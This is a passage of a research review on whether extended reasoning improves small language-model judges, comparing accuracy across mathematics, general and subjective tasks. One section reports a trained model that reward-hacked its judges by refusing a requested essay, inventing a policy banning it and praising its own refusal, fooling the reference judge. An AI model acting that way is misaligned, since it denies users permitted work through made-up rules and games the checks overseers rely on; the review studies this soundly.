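*SLMJury* reports quick accuracy minus reasoned accuracy, so its signs are the reverse of the net effect used here. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.01% to 85.50%, a net effect of −10.5 points. Unreadable replies can't explain the drop, because the program extracted a verdict from 99.8% of the model's reasoned replies. On WinoGrande, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55%, a net effect of +23.1 points.

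Reasoning lowered average accuracy on the three mathematics datasets for 8 of the 13 judges, and raised average accuracy on the three general datasets for 8 of the 13. The paper concludes that the structure of the task determines whether reasoning helps, but both majorities are thin, and the most extreme results go the other way. The largest loss in the study was on WinoGrande, a general dataset, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.6% to 75.5%. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, where Llama-3.2-1B rose from 31.5% to 74.9%.

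The accuracy of a judge's quick verdicts predicts the result better than the domain does. The table groups the 13 judges by the average accuracy of their quick verdicts in each domain, with every dataset weighted equally.

| Domain | Quick accuracy | Judges | Net effect of reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Below 90% | 5 | +2.5 to +29.0 |
| Mathematics | Above 94% | 8 | −8.5 to −0.5 |
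| Science | Below 76% | 4 | +8.3 to +32.1 |
| Science | 82% to 89% | 9 | −4.5 to +4.4 |
| General | Below 75% | 6 | +6.6 to +21.8 |
| General | 79% to 87% | 7 | −7.9 to +3.0 |

Judges with accurate quick verdicts have little room to improve, which explains why the gains were small but not why the eight judges with the best quick verdicts in mathematics all lost accuracy.

These differences are hard to see in the overall scores. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, from 87.56% to 87.81%, although its accuracy fell by 2.6 points in mathematics and rose by 11.6 on general tasks. The overall scores also weight each dataset by its size, so GSM-Plus and HellaSwag together account for 64% of them.

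### Doubts about the general tasks

The gains on general tasks may have little to do with common sense. *SLMJury* attributes Qwen3-4B's improvement on WinoGrande to working through ambiguous pronouns step by step. But the judge already had the letter of the right option, so it could mark the answer without resolving the pronoun. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini scored 85.9% and 91.8%, so Qwen3-4B's 71.4% looks like a peculiarity of that model.

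Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a system prompt giving the judge a persona, such as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher, its overall quick accuracy rose under all six personas. The scores ranged from 88.4% to 89.7%, all higher than its reasoned accuracy with no persona. A better-worded quick prompt could therefore have produced some of the apparent gain from reasoning.

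The scores also have a suspicious ceiling. No judge scored above 88.1% on ARC-Easy or 79.8% on HellaSwag, with or without reasoning, and nearly all the strongest judges finished within a point of those limits. Comparing two letters shouldn't be that hard, so the marking program more likely misread some of the students' answers. One passage in the appendix describes it as taking the first option letter in a reply, which would misread a student who rejects A before choosing C, while another describes a search from the end. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of HellaSwag, a good judge has no room to improve by reasoning, and we can't learn anything about the task from its flat result there.

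### Solving and comparing

The two studies share some judges, so we can compare the same models with and without a reference answer. The left side of the table uses the Reasoning category from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, because it has published figures. The right side is the average over the mathematics datasets in *SLMJury*.

| Judge | No reference: quick | No reference: reasoned | Net effect | Reference: quick | Reference: reasoned | Net effect |
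|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 70.3% | +18.8 | 75.6% | 86.7% | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 86.9% | +21.1 | 89.3% | 91.9% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 96.1% | +19.0 | 96.6% | 94.1% | −2.6 |

The choice of models can't have reversed the sign for Qwen3-4B. But the items and the format differ, since the items on the left side include code and the judge there chooses between two answers.

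Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of why a missing reference matters so much. They assume that a judge without one must solve the problem itself and then accept an answer only if it agrees with its own. Suppose the judge solves a problem correctly with probability *c*, there are *k* possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. It then accepts a correct answer with probability *c* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). If it has to pick the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong, and guesses when its own solution doesn't settle the matter, its accuracy is:

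½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

With four options and *c* at 25%, the level of guessing, the judge picks correctly half the time. When the answers are free-form and *k* is very large, the formula approaches (1 + *c*)/2. By that formula, Qwen3-4B's rise from 77.1% to 96.1% would mean that it went from solving 54% of the problems to 92%. Reasoning is known to help models solve mathematics problems, so we would expect a large gain.

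Supplying the correct answer as a reference removes *c* from the calculation because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it turns judging into comparison. Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts on mathematics were then right 96.6% of the time, so reasoning could add at most 3.4 points. Reasoning instead lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which means it turned at least 2.7% of the right verdicts into wrong ones.

The model is deliberately limited to questions with a single right answer, and Chen and colleagues accept that a judge can sometimes reject an answer by spotting a wrong unit or one false step, without solving the whole problem. The formula also gives a figure that is too high when the judge and the student tend to make the same mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but could tell right answers from wrong ones on factual questions and graduate-level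 science. The tests did not cover whether longer reasoning changed these results.

### How reasoning can spoil a comparison

A judge that starts to reason may stop comparing the student's answer with the reference and begin working on the problem. In the *SLMJury* error analysis, for example, Qwen2.5-3B followed the student's plausible steps and accepted a wrong result. A judge could also solve the problem again, make a mistake, and reject an answer that matched the reference.

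In a third possible case, the judge is right and the answer key is wrong. The program takes the key as the truth, so it counts the judge as wrong. For Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 judges, most of the loss came from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. These four judges lost 4.4 to 6.7 points there, but no more than 2.4 on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. The altered problems may have confused the judges, or some of the GSM-Plus answer keys may be wrong. Reading a sample of the broken verdicts would show which.

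Comparing an answer with a reference isn't always easy, either. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question about a particle's path. The reference is y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the student's answer is x = (3/2)y + 10. These describe the same line, but a judge has to rearrange one equation to see it. Reasoning could well help with such items even when the judge has the reference.

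Many marking prompts resemble the ones in *SLMJury*. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the judge to treat the reference as always correct and to accept any matching final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. When the answers are short numbers, a judge with this prompt has little to think about. This fits the results of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose judges also had reference answers and did about equally well at both effort levels.

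### Separating the reference from the reasoning

There is good evidence that reasoning makes small Qwen3 judges better at judging mathematics and code when they have no reference answer. It is also clear that reasoning lowered the measured accuracy of the stronger judges in *SLMJury* on mathematics, where they had a reference. It is an inference that the reference caused this difference, because the studies differed in other ways too. The judges in one study compared two answers, while those in the other marked a single answer. The quick verdicts also differed in length, as the short explanation from Zhang and colleagues' non-reasoning judge takes far more than ten tokens.

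*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* comes closest to separating the two factors. Besides turning thinking on and off, the researchers gave the non-thinking judges reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Reasoning category, this raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 85.7%, a little under half the gain from thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved from 65.8% to 74.4%, but the smallest judge's accuracy fell slightly, from 51.5% to 50.1%. A reference answer can therefore provide part of the benefit of reasoning, if the judge is good enough to use it.

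The references helped less than the near-perfect quick marking in *SLMJury* might suggest. Another model wrote them, so some may have been wrong. Many of the pairs also contain code, and two correct programs can look quite different, so a judge can't simply match each answer to the reference.

The results table leaves out the fourth condition, thinking with a reference. Even if it were included, a smaller gain from thinking would not by itself show that reasoning worked less well. The 4-billion-parameter judge already scores 85.7% with a reference and no thinking, so thinking could add at most 14.3 points, compared with the 19 it added without a reference.

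Other studies vary one factor at a time. *CLEV* (2025) compared verdict-first prompts with reasoning-first prompts. In a separate test, it removed the reference answer and found that judges of free-form answers became much less reliable. *JuryProbe* (2026) had the same panel of judges assess the same factual claims with and without a trusted reference, to measure how often the panel agreed on a wrong verdict. It used the same verdict format throughout and did not compare quick with reasoned judging.

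*VerifyBench* always gives the judge a reference answer and limits its output to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. Its 3,989 questions are at university or competition level, and human experts labelled the answers. With the 8-token limit, the three Qwen2.5 judges were 78% to 81% accurate on mathematics when they read the student's full solution. The longer limit changed their accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that reasoning made no difference, because the paper describes these models as giving their verdict directly, so they may have left most of the extra tokens unused. The models that do reason, including Qwen3, produced no valid verdicts in 8 tokens, so their accuracy under the two limits can't be compared.

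To settle whether the reference explains the disagreement, the same judges would need to give quick and reasoned verdicts on the same items, both with and without the reference. *SLMJury* already covers the two conditions with the reference and leaves judging without one to future work. Removing the reference and the instruction to compare against it from the paper's prompts would create the other two. If the reference is the cause, reasoning should lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Plus when it has the reference and raise it when it doesn't. If reasoning lowers accuracy in both cases, the cause is more likely to be the single-answer format or the items themselves.

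Such an experiment should report separately how many wrong verdicts reasoning fixes and how many right verdicts it breaks. Giving the judge a reference answer makes its quick verdicts more accurate, so reasoning has fewer errors to fix. This shrinks the net effect of reasoning even if it is no more likely to break a right verdict. People would also need to check the answer key on a sample of items where the reasoned verdict disagrees with it. Otherwise, a judge that correctly rejects a faulty reference would count as overthinking.

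## Subjective judgments

When an AI judge has to pick the more moving of two poems, the closest thing to an answer key is what readers prefer. The judge cannot check its choice by redoing a calculation, as it could in mathematics. A thoughtful critic could defend either poem, praising one for its restraint or the other for its imagery, so a judge that reasons for longer may build a better argument without getting any closer to what most readers think.

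### Preferences as an answer key

People often agree about the qualities of two answers but disagree about which qualities matter most. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared human and model opinions on everyday requests, most of them contested. For a request about using up leftover bananas, human agreement was 1.0 on the answers' individual attributes but only 0.4 on which answer was better overall. Across all cases, the majority of models matched the majority of people on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but on only 13 of 22 overall preferences. Reasoning may help a judge notice what each answer does well, but it doesn't reveal how much weight readers give each quality.

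Each ambiguous item in right-or-wrong marking still had a correct verdict that researchers could settle by hand. For a matter of taste, however, a broken verdict can only mean that the quick verdict matched what most people prefer and the reasoned one did not. Because the judge is there to stand in for people, reasoning makes it worse if it lowers agreement with them, even if their taste is poor.

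Labels from a few people are also noisy. Suppose two thirds of all readers prefer text A to text B. A panel of three readers will favor A only 74% of the time, so a judge that always picks the more popular text will disagree with the panel's label on about a quarter of such pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study with 288 participants, two people agreed on only 56% of choices, as we would expect if opinion split two to one on every item. The model judge matched the majority 72% of the time.

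*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people on subjective questions at least as well as people agree with each other. This is a low bar if people agree with each other only slightly more often than chance.

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a larger model's verdicts as labels. These labels are a weaker standard because they are predictions of what people prefer. If the larger model agrees with people on 80% of pairs, and the judge agrees with the larger model on 90%, the judge's agreement with people could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A judge's agreement with the larger model can therefore rise while its agreement with people falls. Two models may also share a bias, such as favoring long answers, which makes them agree more often without making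 either better at predicting what people prefer.

### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, so that the remaining pairs would differ mainly in originality, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. To be included, a pair needed a score gap of at least one point. At least two of three annotators also had to prefer the same text. When all three have a preference, at least two always agree, so this rule excludes only pairs that someone scored as a tie. Many labels may therefore reflect a two-to-one split.

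Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9% on these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their reasoning ability barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.08). On the English pairs, Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0% and OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no thinking mode, scored 68.7%. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%. Guessing would rarely produce a score that low on 600 pairs, so o3 apparently had consistent preferences that differed from the annotators'.

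These results show that strong reasoning models have no reliable advantage in judging creative writing, but they are weak evidence of how reasoning affects any one judge. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6. The models differ in training as well as reasoning, and all of them were prompted to justify their choice.

The same benchmark provides the most striking figure in favour of reasoning. The abstract compares 52.7% accuracy for scalar reward models with 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring, but the first figure is the average of four models over both languages and the second is one model's score in English.

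| Reward model | Reasons before scoring | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages, which reduces the advantage from 29 points to 12. Even the 12-point figure is uncertain, because the English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

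RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B still did far better than any other judge. But reasoning can't explain why it scored 25 points higher in English than another RM-R1 model of the same size, since both reason before scoring. Their names indicate different starting models, so a difference in training is a more likely cause. Length may also have helped. The researchers tried to match lengths, but the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, and a trained judge could use that as a clue.

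### One criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* allows a closer comparison because it tested judges with and without thinking. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and picked the better answer on a single criterion, such as clarity. The researchers kept a human label only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third declared a tie. This makes the labels much less disputed than those in WritingPreferenceBench.

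| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Verifiable, no thinking | Verifiable, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.09% | 61.04% | 61.96% | 65.85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.16% | 60.61% | 56.92% | 70.70% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.36% | 65.10% | 71.37% | 69.82% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.49% | 64.88% | 71.42% | 73.88% |

Thinking helped both small judges in both categories, with about twice the gain on verifiable reasoning. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 2.5 points on verifiable reasoning and lowered it by 0.6 on open-ended items, a loss of about six in 1,000 judgments that could easily be chance. InternVL3.5-38B was the exception to this pattern, since thinking lowered its accuracy more on verifiable reasoning (1.6 points) than on open-ended items (0.3). The InternVL results are also the cleaner comparison, because the two Qwen versions were trained differently.

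"Verifiable" here describes the question being answered. The researchers kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose by checking the result and had to compare the quality of the reasoning, such as its logic or conciseness. The open-ended category does include some checkable criteria, such as whether an answer describes things that aren't in the image.

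Scores on individual criteria show the difference between predicting taste and finding errors more clearly. On creativity and expressiveness, GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning mode, scored 76%, compared with 63% for o3 and 59% for GPT-5. The order was reversed on avoiding factual and visual errors, where GPT-4o scored 66%, o3 73% and GPT-5 76%. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning helps a judge more with finding errors than with predicting taste, but the comparison is between different models and uses only about 200 judgments per criterion.

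Thinking can also help judges assess open-ended answers on each criterion separately. In many cases, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Qwen3-VL-8B gave differing verdicts on at least one such pair of criteria in 34.5% of these open-ended cases without thinking and 66.5% with thinking. A judge that prefers an answer overall may favour it on every criterion, and reasoning about each one separately seems to weaken that tendency. The prompt required every judge, thinking or not, to write a detailed justification before its verdict, so a comparison with immediate verdicts might have shown a larger difference.

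### When longer reasoning leans one way

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of AI agents that operate a computer. A judge read the full record of a task, including screenshots, and decided for each step which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The researchers compared these decisions with human labels using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight.

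They tested three GPT-5.6 models, listed here from most to least expensive, at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores for feasibility:

| Judge | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 67.5 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| Terra | 65.2 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Luna | 58.9 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Sol and Terra both did worse at maximum effort than with no reasoning, though neither declined steadily, and Luna scored the same at both settings. More effort did help with judging whether a step completed its subgoal, where Sol's score rose from 67.8 to 94.3.

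Sol's performance on feasibility dropped as it shifted toward calling more cases feasible. It called 9.7% of cases infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, while people called 15.3% infeasible. If a menu option seems to be missing, a judge that reasons for longer can always suppose that the option is in an unopened submenu. Reasoning may therefore make it easier to argue for "feasible" than for "infeasible", although the researchers didn't examine the reasoning traces to test this.

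Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are harder to judge because they are more subjective. For example, if a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could justify either verdict on progress. Yet two people working independently agreed closely on both questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.85 for feasibility and 0.87 for progress (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This suggests that most steps have an answer people share, even if it is hard for a model to find. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning can make a judge agree less with people, but weaker evidence that subjectivity is the reason.

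The scores for different effort levels are also harder to compare because they cover slightly different steps. A feasibility decision counted only if the judge had identified the right subgoal, which happened more often at maximum effort.

### People or larger models as the standard

Besides right-or-wrong marking, *SLMJury* had its 16 judges score texts from 1 to 5. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, it compared the judges' scores with human ratings. For MT-Bench, it compared their scores for answers to 80 questions with scores from two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B. Two pairs of Phi-4 judges show the effect of extra training to reason. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

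| Judge | SummEval, compared with people | MT-Bench, compared with larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.372 |

In both pairs, the reasoning-trained model agreed less with people and much more with the larger models. The drops in agreement with people on SummEval are small, but Phi-4-Reasoning's scores were also further from the human ratings, with a mean squared error of 1.84 compared with 1.26 for Phi-4. On MT-Bench, the gap between the two models is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only 80 questions.

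*SLMJury* suggests that reasoning helps a judge assess the overall quality of a conversation. Alternatively, reasoning models may judge alike, since GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model. The material may matter too, because MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding questions, where reasoning can help a judge find real mistakes. Having the two larger models score the SummEval summaries could help separate these explanations. If Phi-4-Reasoning then agreed with them more than Phi-4 did, the difference would come from the choice of standard. If Phi-4 still agreed more, the material would be the more likely cause.

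All the judges had a budget of 8,192 tokens, so the table compares models with different training, not quick verdicts with reasoned ones.

### Training judges to copy a larger model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report the strongest results in favour of more reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b at high effort as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its reasoning traces. They then used the small judges to train other models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

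An 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference rose from 79.9 at low reasoning effort to 86.0 at medium and 89.3 at high, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The average reasoning trace grew from 43 tokens to 982. Reasoning also helped judges choose between two answers, raising an untrained Qwen3-8B judge's agreement with the reference from 79.8% to 85.0% and a trained one's from 90.0% to 94.8%.

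The effort comparison favours the high setting, however, because the reference labels came from gpt-oss-120b at high effort. The high-effort judge was trained on the same kind of trace that produced the labels, while the other judges were trained on shorter ones. Close agreement also did not require reasoning. A trained 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score immediately reached 87.8, or 89.7 when it also had scoring criteria written by the reference judge. The same model scored 41.7 without those criteria before training, so training made a much larger difference than effort did.

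Higher effort also produced better trained models, but only by the reference judge's scores. Models trained with quick judges learned *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. They scored well with the judge used in training while their scores from the reference judge fell. Models trained with high-effort judges scored well with both, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of them, a Llama-3.1-8B model, they found that it was exploiting the reference judge too.

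When asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, this model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and praised its refusal in a note. The reference judge accepted the invented policy and considered a score of 9. The model used the same strategy in every output the researchers inspected, more than 100 in all. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The model had improved only by the judging models' standards, since someone who wanted an essay would have received nothing useful.

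When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's traces, the models trained with those judges again scored well only with their own judge. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from the judges learning the reference judge's way of reasoning.

### Taste, training or the choice of standard

Reasoning can't verify a preference, so there is good theoretical reason to expect it to help judges less as questions become more a matter of taste. The direct evidence for this is thin. In *Multi-Crit*, the small judges fit the prediction but InternVL3.5-38B does not, and both categories mix taste with checkable facts.

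Training explains more of the large differences. It can teach a judge how much readers value originality compared with polish, which the judge can't work out by thinking for longer. This would explain why one reasoning reward model scored far above another of the same size on WritingPreferenceBench. Training only on problems with right answers may not teach this. In *Multi-Crit*, three models became less sensitive to conflicts between criteria after reinforcement learning that had improved them at mathematics and similar tasks.

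The case for reasoning looks stronger than it is because the large gains on MT-Bench and in the study by Liu and colleagues measure agreement with other models rather than with people. When people supplied the labels, the results were mixed. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored high on creative writing and small judges improved modestly, but Phi-4-Reasoning did slightly worse, as did Sol and Terra on feasibility. A developer who wants to predict human preferences should therefore give little weight to a reasoning judge's agreement with a larger model until people have rated a sample of the same items.

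Human ratings should record how divided people were, because a majority label can't show whether reasoning has made a judge overstate their agreement. Suppose 60% of readers prefer text A. A quick judge that gives A a probability of 0.60 matches their opinion exactly, while a reasoned judge that gives A 0.99 greatly overstates it. Both pick A, so both are scored as correct. Comparing each judge's probability with the share of people who chose A would show the difference.

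## Model family, size and effort setting

Extra reasoning can help one judge and hurt another, even when both mark the same answer from the same prompt. In *SLMJury*, where small judges marked answers against a reference, reasoning raised one judge's overall accuracy by 22 points and lowered another's by 3. Some models may be more prone to harmful overthinking, but some may have started with more accurate quick verdicts, leaving more correct verdicts for reasoning to overturn.

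### Results by judge

The table gives each judge's results over all eight datasets. The last column estimates the net effect from the judge's quick accuracy alone.

| Judge | Quick accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Net effect (points) | Estimate from quick accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +8.45 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +1.85 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 | −0.3 |
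| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −1.53 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | +5.99 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | −0.76 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | +9.17 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +22.38 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | +2.01 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 | +0.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 87.61% | −0.61 | −0.6 |
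| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 | −1.2 |

In the Qwen3 family, the net effect of reasoning falls with every step up in size. The break-even formula can explain this even if larger models don't reason worse. Suppose reasoning fixes 40% of wrong verdicts and breaks 6% of right ones in every Qwen3 judge. Out of 100 items, the smallest judge starts with 32 wrong verdicts, so reasoning fixes about 13 and breaks about 4. The largest starts with only 10 or 11 wrong, so reasoning fixes about 4 and breaks about 5. In this example, the net effect falls because the largest judge has fewer wrong verdicts to fix and more right ones to break.

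Those two rates give a break-even accuracy of 87% and match all five Qwen3 results to within 0.7 points. Other rates could also fit, because *SLMJury* reports accuracies but not the number of verdicts fixed and broken. A large judge could just as well break fewer verdicts and also fix fewer.

The same rates, fitted only to Qwen3, also predict the change in accuracy to within 2.3 points for five of the eight judges from other families. The three misses suggest real differences between models. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same quick accuracy, yet reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the first and raised it by 9.2 for the second. Llama-3.1-8B is the best candidate for a model that overthinks. It is the only judge that lost accuracy on all eight datasets, and it lost 3 points overall although the Qwen3 rates predict no change.

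The largest gain deserves less weight because reasoning improved on quick verdicts that were close to useless. The two student models answered about 68% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would score about 68%. Llama-3.2-1B scored below that in both modes, and Qwen3-0.6B's quick verdicts only matched it.

GSM-Plus, where the strongest judges lost most, makes up a third of the items. It accounts for more than 90% of the overall loss in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Without it, the net effects in the Qwen3 family, from smallest to largest, are +6.8, +2.6, +3.3, −0.1 and −0.1 points, and Phi-4 loses 0.3. On the remaining items, reasoning helps the smaller judges and has little net effect on the larger ones.

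### Task structure or capability

*SLMJury* attributes the effect to the structure of the task rather than the judge's capability, because the effect can change sign between domains within one judge. If that were right, judges should generally lose accuracy in mathematics and gain it on the general tasks. Only four of the 13 do: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Eight either gain in both domains or lose in both, though Qwen3-8B's loss on the general tasks is a negligible 0.03 points. Llama-3.2-3B does the reverse, gaining 3.7 points in mathematics and losing 1.9 on the general tasks.

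A judge's overall capability doesn't explain the results either, because reasoning can help a judge in one domain and hurt it in another. Quick accuracy within a domain is a better guide. Qwen2.5-7B's quick verdicts were right 95.9% of the time in mathematics and 58.7% of the time on the general tasks. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points in mathematics and raised it by 21.8 points on the general tasks. The break-even formula applies both here and to the comparison between sizes, because quick accuracy depends on both the judge and the task. Llama-3.2-3B remains an exception, since reasoning improved its accuracy in the domain where its quick accuracy was higher.

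The size pattern is also weaker when judges have no reference answer. Reasoning improved all three Qwen3 judges tested by Zhang and colleagues. They observe that larger models have less room for improvement because their verdicts without reasoning are already better. But their two larger judges had nearly equal accuracy without reasoning, and the bigger one gained more from reasoning. We therefore can't predict the effect of reasoning from parameter count alone.

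### What a family name covers

Reasoning can affect models of similar size very differently. In *SLMJury*, it changed accuracy by −3.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, −1.5 for Qwen3-8B and +9.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. These models differ in whether they have a thinking mode and in their instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. *SLMJury* suggests that Qwen2.5's instruction training concentrated on mathematics, which would explain why its quick verdicts outside mathematics were poor and why reasoning could improve them. This is a guess, because the paper did not control for differences in architecture or training data.

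The instructions given to a judge also change how reasoning affects its accuracy. *SLMJury* tested its persona prompts on five judges. With no persona, reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 3.1 points. With a strict reviewer persona, it lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. With a lenient teacher persona, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points, because leniency had lowered the accuracy of the quick verdicts by 10 points. Phi-4-mini's loss from reasoning grew from 0.6 points to 11.2 under the strict persona, and Qwen3-4B's small gain became a loss under all six personas. Changing the persona prompt could therefore change how models rank by how much they overthink.

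### Training a judge to reason

A thinking mode comes from further training, and the way a developer does that training can decide whether reasoning appears to help. Wu and colleagues also trained versions of their Fast-Slow judge that skipped the first stage, in which it learns to give quick verdicts. These are the accuracies of the reasoned verdicts:

| Model | First stage | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
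|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Skipped | 89.8% | 85.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Included | 90.5% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Skipped | 87.6% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Included | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |

Without the first stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 14.3 points lower on JudgeBench, often because it reached no definite verdict. The complete judge scored 67.0% with quick verdicts and 2.4 points higher with reasoning. Someone who compared its quick verdicts with the reasoning-only version, which lacks the first stage, would find a 12-point loss and might mistakenly blame overthinking. Failing to reach a verdict is also a different problem from overturning a correct one through reasoning.

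Wu and colleagues think the first stage gives the model an intuitive basis for judgment that keeps its later reasoning stable. But the stage also penalises the model for assigning probability to any token other than A or B, so it may mainly teach the model to answer A or B. Counting the missing verdicts would help to separate these explanations. The collapse affected only the smaller model on the hardest benchmark. Without the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1.7 points lower on JudgeBench and more than 4 points lower on each of the other benchmarks.

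The Phi-4 models in *SLMJury* show that more training to reason can either improve or worsen judging. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 88.2% and 88.8%, above Phi-4's reasoned verdicts (87.2%) but below its quick ones (89.6%). The smaller Phi-4-mini-Reasoning scored 83.3%, compared with 87.6% for Phi-4-mini's reasoned verdicts. Only 1.7% of Phi-4-mini-Reasoning's replies had no readable verdict, so missing verdicts can't explain the whole gap.

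### Differences that can look like overthinking

A higher temperature can lower accuracy even when the reasoning is just as good. *SLMJury* set the temperature to zero for quick verdicts but to 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoned ones. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict a 90% probability on every item. It will be right every time if it always picks its most likely verdict, but only 90% of the time if it samples from those probabilities. This could explain part of the larger Qwen3 judges' loss in accuracy, but not the losses of Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, which ran at temperature zero in both modes.

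Extra reasoning can also look harmful when the model's reasoning was simply cut off. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models on mathematics and science questions with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On 11.7% of the GSM8K problems, Qwen-3 32B answered correctly at one limit but wrongly at a higher one. When the researchers counted only finished replies, the figure fell to 3.3%. Across models and benchmarks, 3% to 19% of items still showed such a loss, and 86% to 94% of the affected items showed it in only one of the four models. The researchers conclude that overthinking is real and depends on the model.

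The study's design makes that doubtful, because a token limit only stops a reply that runs too long. At temperature zero, a reply that finishes within 1,024 tokens should be the same with a limit of 2,048, unless the prompt tells the model about the limit. Reversals between finished replies therefore look more like random variation in how the provider runs the model, which would also produce little overlap between models.

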